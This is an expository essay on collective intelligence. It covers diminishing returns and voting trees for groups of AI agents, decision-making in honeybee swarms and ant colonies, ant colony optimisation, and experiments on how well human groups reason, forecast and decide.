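Returns can diminish in ways other than a power law. In an essay on large groups of AI agents, the futurist Ramez Naam ranks patterns of returns from super-linear, where doubling the workers more than doubles the output, down to those that level off altogether. The table shows the output of groups of different sizes under some of these patterns, taking one worker's output as 1.

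| Returns | 10 workers | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Power law, λ = 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 | 16,000 |
| Power law, λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic, one more unit per tenfold increase | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Saturating, Amdahl's law with 5% serial work | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |

Under a power law, doubling the output always takes the same multiple of workers. Naam calculates that this multiple is 4 at an exponent of 0.5, 32 at 0.2 and 1,024 at 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in workers adds a fixed amount of output, so each doubling of output takes a larger multiple of workers than the last.

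Small groups are a poor guide to which pattern holds. With ten workers, the saturating example does better than either power law, but with a million it is far behind both. It still beats the logarithmic example at a million workers, although Naam ranks saturation below logarithmic growth. The logarithmic example has no ceiling, but it would need 10¹⁹ workers to reach 20.

The choice of measure also affects the curve. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger AI teams shows logarithmic returns or worse in solving harder problems, though he wishes there were more data. A score capped at 100% has to flatten eventually, even if the group keeps getting better at problems outside the test.

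### One strong agent or many weaker ones

Someone running AI agents can often either give one agent the whole computing budget or split it among many. Liu and colleagues model this choice for questions with two possible answers. An agent's edge is its accuracy minus its error rate, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.1. If one agent gets the whole budget *B*, its edge grows in proportion to *B*^β. The exponent β measures how much an agent gains from extra computation, and it differs between models and tasks.

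The alternative is to run many agents on small budgets and combine their votes. Ideally one agent would read all the messages, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of 100,000 tokens holds at most 1,000 messages of 100 tokens each. Beyond that limit, the agents have to form a tree, in which each group of *b* agents passes its majority vote up to the next level, where those votes are grouped and combined by majority again.

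As long as the edge is small, each layer of the tree multiplies it by

α = γ [ρ + (1 − ρ)*g*].

Here *g* is the factor by which a majority vote of *b* independent members would multiply a small edge. It is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. The correlation ρ is the fraction of cases in which the model assumes the whole group votes alike, so that voting gains nothing. The last factor, γ, is the share of the edge that survives each message.

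If α is 1 or less, every added layer brings the result closer to a coin toss. For groups of five whose votes arrive reversed 20% of the time, this happens once the correlation reaches about 0.24. If α is above 1, the edge grows with each layer up to a ceiling. With the same reversal rate and a correlation of 0.1, that ceiling is 78% accuracy, no matter how many agents take part.

While the edge is growing, it rises with the number of agents *N* as *N*^s, where *s* = log α / log *b*. Liu and colleagues show that the tree can outperform one agent with the same budget only under three conditions:

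- The exponent *s* is greater than β, so that adding agents pays off faster than strengthening one.
- The budget is above a threshold, which rises with the cost of messages.
- The tree has not yet come close to its ceiling.

Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and a single agent using all of it is right 55% of the time. The same budget could be split among 125 agents in a tree with three layers of groups of five, giving each agent 550 tokens for thinking and about 250 for messages. Let the correlation be 0.1 and let 5% of votes arrive reversed, which makes *s* about 0.3. If β is 0.2, the tree is right about 57% of the time, more often than the single agent. If β is 0.4, cutting an agent's budget lowers its accuracy much more, and the tree is right only about 53% of the time.

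The tree is still less accurate than one agent that could read all 125 votes directly. With β at 0.2, that agent would be right about 63% of the time, because each vote would go through only one handover and the margins inside the small groups would count.

A majority of *b* members can multiply a small edge by at most √*b*, so *s* cannot exceed one half. A tree of simple votes therefore has no lasting advantage if a single agent's edge grows at least as fast as the square root of its budget. Agents that exchange reasons or check each other's work might exceed this limit, but they also use more tokens. Liu and colleagues tested the boundary between growth and collapse only in simulations built on the model's assumptions. They offer the theory as a way to find the main bottleneck, not to predict exact scores.

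### Why a speed-up is not reach

Amdahl's speed-up is the time one worker would need to do a task alone divided by the time the group needs. The speed-up is undefined if one worker could never do the task.

The other formulas have the same gap. The exponent λ treats ideas as interchangeable, so if the number of ideas rises from 10 to 25, the extra 15 could all be ones that any one of the researchers would have had eventually. In the model of Liu and colleagues, if each agent is right only half the time, the group is also right only half the time, however many agents vote.

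Amdahl's formula also assumes that someone has found a way to split the task, which is often the hardest step in an open problem. Mathematicians can't tell what share of a proof is serial before they know how to prove the conjecture.

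## Insect colonies and the algorithms modelled on them

Insect colonies are the standard example of a swarm, a group whose members reach a result through local interaction, with little or no central direction. A colony needs no one to set a voting rule, as a committee does, or to split up the work, as a corporation does. Biologists can give the same problem to a colony and to one of its members, which is much harder to do with a company.

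### How honeybees choose a nest

In late spring, the queen of a strong honeybee colony leaves the hive with about half the workers. The swarm of up to 10,000 bees clusters on a branch while a few hundred scouts from the swarm look for a new home. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino describe the search in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, a 2006 article in American Scientist.

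The scouts search separately and find a dozen or more cavities, usually in trees. They prefer one that holds over 20 litres, with a small entrance several metres above the ground. A scout who finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle and length of the run indicate where the site is. She may dance 100 circuits or more on her first return from an excellent site, but only about a dozen for a mediocre one. Bees who follow the dance fly out to inspect the site and dance for it only if they like it too.

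This last step keeps the errors of different scouts from becoming too correlated. Christian List and two colleagues (2009) modelled the process. They attribute the swarm's reliability to the way scouts rely on each other to learn which sites to visit but judge the sites for themselves.

Each time a scout returns from the same site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops. A bee who starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, whereas one who starts with 30 performs 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. The fading also makes scouts give up on poor sites sooner. In a computer model by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, swarms often split between two sites when dances faded more slowly, and took longer to decide when dances faded faster.

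Scouts also interrupt each other. A scout who has visited one site butts her head against a bee dancing for another and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One of these stop signals rarely has an immediate effect, but several make the dancer likely to quit. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) took two swarms in turn to an island with no natural nest sites and offered each a pair of identical boxes. They painted the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow. Before the swarms had decided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from their own. With two boxes, 66% of dancers received stop signals, compared with 26% in two other swarms that were offered only one.

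The decision happens at the nest site. Once about 15 scouts are visible there at once, which means roughly 150 are visiting it, the scouts return to the cluster and stir the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. To test whether this quorum triggers the move, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to take off, compared with 196 minutes with one box. Warming up usually takes an hour or more, and by then the remaining dancers have nearly always switched to the winning site or stopped. Swarms that took off while the dancers were still divided couldn't fly away.

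### Breaking a tie

The value of stop signals is easiest to see in a model. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* sets one out for any number of options. With two equally good sites, let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each, and U the share who are uncommitted. Then

rate of change of A = *d*U − *a*A + *r*UA − *s*AB,

and the equation for B is the same with A and B swapped. Scouts discover a site at rate *d*, abandon it at rate *a*, recruit uncommitted scouts at rate *r* and stop scouts from the other camp at rate *s*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

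rate of change of (A − B) = (*r*U − *a*)(A − B).

Both camps lose equally many scouts to stop signals, so the signals don't directly change one camp's lead over the other. They do increase U, the uncommitted scouts. A lead can grow only while U is greater than *a*/*r*, where *a* is the abandonment rate and *r* the recruitment rate, because only then does recruitment outpace abandonment.

Suppose *d* is 0.1 per hour, *a* is 0.2 and *r* is 1, so a lead grows only if U exceeds 20%. Without stop signals, the camps settle at 42% each, which leaves 16% uncommitted, so any lead shrinks and the swarm is deadlocked. If *s* is 1, equal camps would leave 38% uncommitted, so a lead of a few bees grows until about 77% of scouts support one site and 3% the other. The model in the stop-signal study also stays deadlocked until signalling passes a critical rate, above which the swarm picks one of the equal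 sites at random.

Seeley and colleagues point out that a well-known model of decisions in primate brains has the same structure. In that model, groups of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for different options, lose some of it over time and inhibit each other, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. The processes are similar in form, but the parts of a swarm are far more capable than the parts of a brain, since each bee has nearly a million neurons and can judge a whole cavity.

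### How often swarms choose well

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, offered each of five swarms a choice between one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. Four swarms chose the large box. If swarms chose at random, at least four of the five would pick the large box less than 1% of the time. In two of the four successful trials, scouts found the large box about four hours after a small one, and the swarm still chose it. In the one trial where the swarm did not choose the large box, the bees that had visited it hardly danced, and nobody knows why.

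Five trials are too few to say how reliable swarms are, since the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Seeley and Buhrman also had to define quality by the bees' own preferences, because they didn't yet know whether colonies do better in the larger boxes.

The choice probably wasn't very hard, either. In a separate test, scouts performed nearly three times as many waggle runs per dance for a 40-litre box as for a 15-litre one, so a single bee who visited all five boxes might well have chosen correctly. But dances for the same box varied a lot, and pooling many of them protects the swarm from one scout's error. The swarm also searches far more ground in an afternoon than one bee could. These are gains in accuracy and throughput, but the experiment gives no evidence that a swarm can solve kinds of problems that a single bee can't.

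### Trails and lock-in

Ants often coordinate without meeting. A forager who finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical signal, on her way home, and the ants who follow it add more. Biologists call this stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment rather than direct messages. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build. When a team of longhorn crazy ants carries food over rough ground, other ants remove gravel-sized obstacles from its path. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* traces this behaviour to fresh pheromone marks. An ant that comes across a fresh mark may start clearing, which gets the load home sooner.

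People can work on a shared object in a similar way. In *Solving Pictorial Jigsaw Puzzle by Stigmergy-inspired Internet-based Human Collective Intelligence* (2018), groups of up to ten people assembled picture puzzles online. Groups of two or three were nearly 50% faster than one person, and larger groups were faster still.

The classic experiments on pheromone trails used a bridge with two branches. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues in Brussels placed such a bridge between a nest of Argentine ants and a food source. When the branches were equally long, the ants at first used both, but nearly all of them ended up on one, and which one varied between trials. If A ants have already used the first branch and B the second, the researchers found that the next ant takes the first with a probability of roughly

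(20 + A)² / [(20 + A)² + (20 + B)²].

After 100 ants have taken one branch and 20 the other, the next ant has a 90% chance of taking the busier branch, although only 83% of the earlier ants took it. Small early differences therefore grow. A colony also needs enough ants to settle on a trail. *The Trail Less Traveled* reports a simulation in which ants that couldn't tell similar amounts of pheromone apart showed no clear preference for a trail until the number of foragers passed a threshold.

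When one branch was twice as long as the other, most colonies settled on the short one. No ant had to compare the two, because ants on the short branch returned sooner and its trail built up first. But when the researchers opened only the long branch and added the short one half an hour later, the colony usually stayed on the long one. According to the formula, after 300 crossings of the long branch only about one ant in 250 would try the short one. The pheromone also evaporated too slowly for the colony to abandon its old route.

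Black garden ants can escape this trap because individual ants use their own memory as well as the trail. An ant on a long detour often notices that she is heading in the wrong direction and turns back, so colonies can switch to a short branch that appears late, even though the trail alone would keep them on the long one.

### Colonies against single ants

*Temnothorax* ants will choose between two possible nests either as a colony or alone. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (2013), Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues varied how much the two nests differed in quality. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but lone ants did better when it was large.

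They attribute both results to positive feedback. Slightly more ants recruit to the better nest, and recruitment magnifies the difference until it decides the outcome. When the choice is easy, a single ant needs little help, but a colony can still build support for the worse nest before enough ants have seen the better one. Colonies also put less effort than lone ants into comparing options, according to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices*.

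The advantage on hard choices doesn't require sophisticated members. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* simulates scouts that only accept or reject each site. When two sites are nearly equal, most scouts accept both or reject both. Only a scout whose standard falls between the two can tell them apart, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

Colonies also cope better with many options. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, lone ants suffered more from overload than colonies did when choosing a nest, because each ant in a colony assessed only a few sites. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises other experiments, which found that decoys (inferior options added to a choice) swayed single ants but not colonies.

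However, a lone ant may be an unfairly weak basis for comparison. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes that workers rarely decide anything in isolation and didn't evolve to live alone.

### Ants and people move the same load

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, used a puzzle that can be built at any size. Ants and people had to move a large T-shaped object through two narrow openings, and the obvious first moves led to dead ends. The ants pulled the object because they took it for food. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture and wore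 surgical masks and sunglasses, so they had to communicate as the ants did, through the forces on the load.

*My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, by the blogger Marco Giancotti, gives approximate success rates for ants and people on a puzzle. Very few single ants solved it, while small groups did so about half the time and large groups always did, given enough attempts. About 60% of people working alone solved it in under 13 attempts. Groups that couldn't communicate freely did so about 17% of the time, and groups that could talk about 75%.

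The ants' improvement seems to come from a kind of memory that no single ant has. In the model by Dreyer and colleagues, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then pulls whichever way the load is moving. With 80 ants, no newcomer can change the direction much, so the load keeps going, slides along the wall and often finds the opening. Small groups wander and get stuck. But momentum alone would still leave large groups stuck in some dead ends. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told CORDIS in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that individual ants then use their knowledge of the way home to free the group.

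Of the insect experiments, this comes closest to showing reach, though comparing the group with a single ant overstates the group's advantage. If just one ant in fifty could solve the puzzle alone, then among 80 ants working separately, each in her own small maze, at least one would succeed 80% of the time. By the any-of-n yardstick, the large group's advantage could therefore be quite small.

The silent human groups probably did badly for more than one reason. People tended to go along with the first pull and to choose the move they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious, wrong one. They also couldn't all see the whole maze from where they stood. Groups that could talk avoided most of this loss but gained little over individuals. Dreyer and colleagues report that talking groups marginally outperformed individuals, but their laboratory's summary, the Weizmann Institute's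 *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, reports that these groups did only as well as their average member and no better than their best. The talking groups also spent a long time discussing each move. Nobody had pen and paper or much time to prepare, so the result is weak evidence about planned human work.

### Ant colony optimisation

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Marco Dorigo turned trail-laying into a method for finding short routes, which became known as ant colony optimisation. In the travelling salesman problem, the aim is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Simulated ants build complete trips one city at a time. In a simple version, an ant chooses each next city with a probability proportional to

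pheromone on the connection / length of the connection.

When all the ants have finished, the program updates every connection:

new pheromone = (1 − *e*) × old pheromone + the sum of *Q*/*L* over the ants that used it.

Here *e* is the share of pheromone that evaporates, *L* is the length of an ant's whole trip and *Q* is a constant. Shorter trips therefore leave more pheromone. Evaporation makes old trails fade, which happened too slowly with the Argentine ants.

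Suppose four cities, A, B, C and D, lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4, so the diagonals are 5. Every connection starts with a pheromone level of 1. One ant goes round the edge, A–B–C–D–A, a trip of length 14. Another uses both diagonals, A–B–D–C–A, a trip of length 16. With *e* = 0.5 and *Q* = 14, the first ant adds 14/14 = 1 to each connection it used, and the second adds 14/16 = 0.875.

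| Connections | Length | After evaporation | Added by the ants | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 3 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.875 | 2.375 |
| B–C and D–A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A–C and B–D | 5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.375 |

For an ant starting at A, this round raised the chance of making the shortest trip from 44% to 51% and lowered the chance of making the longest, of length 18, from 23% to 13%. Over many rounds the ants concentrate on good routes, but they can also settle on a poor one if the evaporation is too slow or the early trips are unlucky.

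Conventional methods are much better than ant algorithms at the travelling salesman problem. Dorigo's first version fell further behind the best methods as the number of cities grew, and later versions became competitive mainly by adding local search, a conventional technique that improves each finished tour by swapping connections. In 2006, researchers using a conventional solver called Concorde found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Ant algorithms have done better on some other problems. Around 2000, one that included local search was among the best methods for ordering tasks when some have to come before others, and another did well in simulations of routing data through networks with changing traffic.

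The success of such algorithms encouraged many imitations, based on everything from bats to improvising musicians. Kenneth Sörensen, an operations researcher, criticised this trend in *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed* (2015), arguing that new vocabulary often hides old methods. He also argued that researchers tune their own algorithm and show that it beats a few rivals on selected test problems, without explaining why it works. One of his examples was harmony search, the algorithm based on musicians, which another researcher had identified as a special case of a method from the 1970s. Sörensen objected to using a metaphor as a substitute for analysis, not to such search methods in general. Dorigo himself later joined the critics, and in 2019 he and two colleagues argued that an algorithm based on "intelligent water drops" was a special case of ant colony optimisation.

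### What carries over from insects

The insects' mechanisms carry over to other systems better than their results do. Engineers can use recruitment, fading, cross-inhibition and a quorum to let simple robots agree without a leader, and some companies sell similar systems for human groups. But the mechanisms have to fit the task. In the bee model, a quorum of 15 to 20 scouts best balanced speed and accuracy. This is close to the 10 to 20 that real swarms use, presumably because natural selection had a very long time to adjust the number. A designer with a new problem has to find such settings by analysis or trial and error.

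Natural selection also settled what counts as a good answer for insect colonies. Scouts check at least six properties of a nest cavity, but the swarm doesn't have to work out which properties matter. A research group often has to discover what would count as a solution, and neither nest choice nor trail-laying includes a way to do that. The rules that colonies follow can also fail badly outside the conditions they evolved for. Army ants that lose their trail, for example, sometimes follow each other in a circle until they die.

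Insects in a colony also have little reason to deceive each other. Feinerman describes an ant colony as a family of sisters with common interests. Honeybee workers rarely reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly through the colony's success, and a scout gains nothing by exaggerating the merits of her site. If rival departments chose a new office by the bees' method, each would have good reason to exaggerate the merits of the building that suited it best.

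## Experiments with human groups

Psychologists usually remove such conflicts of interest from their experiments by giving everybody in a group the same goal. Even then, groups often do worse than the same people working separately. On a few kinds of problem, groups do better than their best member.

### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the middle one of the 787 guesses was 1,207 lb and that the ox weighed 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that both numbers were slightly wrong. The middle guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, which was also the average of all the guesses.

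The exact match was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so even with independent errors and no shared bias, the average of 787 guesses would typically be off by about 2 lb. That is still far more accurate than most entrants, half of whom were off by at least 35 lb. One entrant also guessed exactly 1,197 lb and won, so the average only tied with the best individual guess. But taking the average didn't require knowing in advance which entrant to trust.

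Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that most of the entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged the meat on living animals as part of their job. The contest is therefore better evidence for averaging skilled judgements than for averaging the opinions of people who know little about the subject.

### Puzzles with checkable answers

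Galton's entrants didn't work together. In 1932, the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four who could talk. According to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, groups solved the puzzles much more often than individuals did, except for the last two, which nobody solved. On those two, though, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually spotted the mistake.

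Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out in 1955 that groups can outperform individuals on puzzles even if their members never help each other, because a group of four is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues at the University of Illinois used a tougher standard in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), comparing each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. The students, 760 of them according to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*, had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, learned the answer in letters, then guessed one letter's value and learned whether they were right. For example, if A + B = CD, C must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17.

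Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs had no such advantage, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. The groups of three or more also proposed more complex equations, from which they could learn more per trial, so they weren't just picking the best of their members' separate solutions. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) likewise found that groups of three beat the best individuals on a similar number puzzle.

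This is some of the best evidence that talking can improve a group's reasoning beyond what its members would achieve separately, but the gain is limited. The researchers counted trials rather than hours, so a long argument over an equation did not count against a group. The best individuals also solved these puzzles, but they needed more trials.

Groups do less well when members can't prove that an answer is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and four separate individuals looked for the rule behind a set of examples. The groups rejected implausible rules as well as the best individual did, but found the correct rule only as well as the second-best. Members can refute a rule with one counterexample, but they can't prove a rule correct when several may fit all the examples so far.

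### Forecasting teams

From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had thousands of volunteers estimate the probability of future world events in a tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the individuals in the first year.

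The project then grouped its most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams of about a dozen, and these teams also beat prediction markets, in which people bet on events. That success is weaker evidence that teamwork helps, because the project had chosen these people for their skill. The first-year comparison doesn't have this problem, though teammates may have put in more hours than people working alone.

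The project's statisticians also made averaged forecasts more accurate by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. To see why this can help, suppose four people all think an event has a 50% chance, and each then learns a different fact that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%. But if the four facts are independent pieces of evidence, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew all four would put the probability at about 97%. Teams needed less of this correction than separate forecasters did, presumably because their members had already shared some of what they knew.

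### Ropes, shouting and brainstorming

In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope. Alone, they averaged about 85 kg. In groups of seven they averaged 65 kg each, and in groups of fourteen 61 kg, so fourteen men together pulled about as hard as ten men pulling separately. This drop in output per person as a group grows is called the Ringelmann effect.

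Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, since people rarely pull at the same moment. Later experiments showed that they also try less hard. In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Students who wrongly believed that one other person was shouting with them made 82% as much noise as they did alone. When they wrongly believed that five others were shouting, they made 74% as much. In real groups of six, the noise per person fell to 36% of the solo level, so coordination losses were larger than the loss of effort. The researchers called the loss of effort social loafing. It largely disappeared in a later experiment in which students believed that the experimenters could measure each person's noise.

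Groups lose output in a different way when they brainstorm. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In experiments published in 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested several explanations for why the opposite tends to happen. Groups of four produced only about half as many different ideas as nominal groups of four, whose members worked alone.

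Most of the loss came from waiting to speak. In the last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms, with lights that showed when someone else was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced about as few ideas as ordinary groups, even when they couldn't hear what the others said. Those who could talk whenever they liked produced roughly twice as many.

A group that doesn't have to take turns can avoid this loss. In 1993, Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich had people type ideas into a shared computer system, where they could read each other's suggestions. Groups of twelve produced more ideas than twelve people working separately, and groups of six produced about as many as six people working separately.

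### Hidden profiles

A committee should be especially useful when its members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* with 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose a student president from three fictional candidates. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups, every member read everything about all three. In others, the researchers divided the facts so that each member got a misleading picture, but the group together still had all the information. The table shows one of the two ways they did this, leaving out neutral facts.

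| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good points in total | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad points in total | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Good points each member read | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Bad points each member read | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and researchers have since adapted it for groups of AI agents. A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but by only 18% of the 38 groups that had divided information and reached a decision. Before the discussion, 23% of the members of groups with divided information had preferred A, so these groups would have done slightly better to let a randomly chosen member decide. In all seven that chose A, at least two members had already favoured him.

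Stasser and Titus explain this partly by which facts come up in discussion. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, members of groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than they had before it, although in most groups everyone had already read those points.

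Many later experiments found the same pattern. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Sharing more of what only one member knew led to better decisions. Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) also found this in groups of three that tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information that a group discussed affected the quality of its decision.

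In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose an inferior option most of the time, even though the researchers gave all members the same preferences and financial incentives to find the best one. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden profile to online groups of 4 to 32 people and found that members of medium-sized groups did best. They suggest that larger groups share more facts but find it harder to clear up misunderstandings.

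*Beyond group level* estimates that almost half of all groups would fail to solve hidden profiles even if they exchanged all the relevant information, because people judge new facts in light of what they already prefer. A chairperson who makes everyone report what they know would therefore solve only part of the problem. Having members read all the facts before they form an opinion might also help.

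### When members influence each other

Researchers long thought that people should make estimates separately, because influencing one another makes their errors more correlated. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Zurich, who answered the same questions about Swiss geography and crime statistics five times. Some saw other people's answers between rounds. Their estimates grew more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

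Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds. However, Centola describes a reanalysis of their data in which the group's average did not change significantly but individuals became significantly more accurate, so the students had learned something from each other. The main harm was to anyone who took their agreement as a sign that they were right.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that influence can also improve a group's average answer. They had 1,360 people answer questions online, most of them in networks of 40 and the rest in control groups without contact. In some networks, everybody saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own answer twice. The average answers of these networks became more accurate, mainly because people whose first guess was good changed it less than the others did.

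Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets, and three people guess 95, 130 and 150, an average of 125. Each then sees the average of the other two guesses.

| Who revises | New guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway towards the others | 117.5, 126.25, 131.25 | 125 |
| The most accurate person keeps their guess | 95, 126.25, 131.25 | 117.5 |
| The least accurate person keeps their guess | 117.5, 126.25, 150 | 131.25 |

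Social influence leaves a group's average estimate unchanged if everyone adjusts equally towards the others. It improves the average if the people who know more are harder to sway, and worsens it if the people who know less are harder to sway. Becker and colleagues also tested networks in which everyone saw one central person's answer. The average moved towards that answer, so whether it improved depended on whether the answer lay in the direction of the truth. Centola adds that networks reliably improve estimates only when they have more than about 30 people, and that the same networks can make a group less accurate when it chooses between fixed options.

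Too much contact can also stop a group from exploring a difficult problem. In another experiment that Centola describes, data scientists competed in teams. In some teams, members could see all their teammates' solutions, and in others they saw only their neighbours'. None of the fully connected teams found the best solution, while half of the sparsely connected ones did. When everyone can see the first decent solution, they tend to copy it and stop looking for a better one.

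*Why working in big groups won't help you solve big problems* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 investigated a simulated terrorist plot. The most closely connected groups found 5% more information than the least connected, but the least connected produced 17.5% more theories. A research group may therefore do best if its members share data freely but wait longer before sharing their conclusions.

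### A general factor of group intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor in groups. They gave 192 small groups a variety of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, this single factor accounted for 43–44% of the variation in performance between groups across the tasks.

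A group's score on this factor also helped predict how well it would do on a further task. The correlation was 0.52 for playing checkers against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design task, so the score accounted for about 27% and 8% of the variation in performance. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated at only 0.15 with the factor. Groups scored higher if their members took turns more equally in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* later reported a factor that accounted for 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated by text.

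Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and argued that it was weak because performance on most of the tasks had little in common, and a few groups that put little effort into everything could make a general factor appear where none existed. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published three studies with 312 people. They accepted that groups differ in general ability but thought that this mostly reflects their members' intelligence. Individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, a result that *High-performing teams* treats as the main rival to Woolley's account. Bates and Gupta also found no benefit from equal turn-taking.

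A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation, so the two accounts differ greatly. The emotion test may be part of the reason. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* notes that many people score near the top of it, which makes it a poor measure of differences between them. The groups were also small, and the tests they took varied between studies.

The largest analysis so far is by Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), who combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust general factor and concluded that the way a group works together predicts its score better than its members' individual skill does. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check, but the large sample makes it harder to dismiss the factor as the result of a few lazy groups.

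Some groups therefore probably do better than others across a range of short tasks. It is still unclear how much of this comes from good teamwork and how much from able members. Neither explanation would show that groups are more intelligent than individuals, because the factor only compares groups with each other. If every group performed half as well as its members would separately, the same groups would still rank highest.

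### Linking minds more closely

In all these experiments, people had to express their thoughts before anyone else could use them. Brain-to-brain interfaces pass signals from one brain to another without speech or gestures. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington had five groups of three people play a game like Tetris with their brains connected. Two senders in each group could see whether the falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two flickering lights, and electrodes on the scalp detected which. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then conveyed each answer, making the receiver see a flash of light for yes but not for no. The receivers, who couldn't see where the block had to land, made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

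Each sender's answer was a single yes or no, whereas speech carries roughly 39 bits of information per second. The receiver learned what the senders had decided, more slowly than if they had nodded, but did not share their memories or reasons. Such experiments show that a direct link is possible, but they give no evidence that linked people think better than people who talk.

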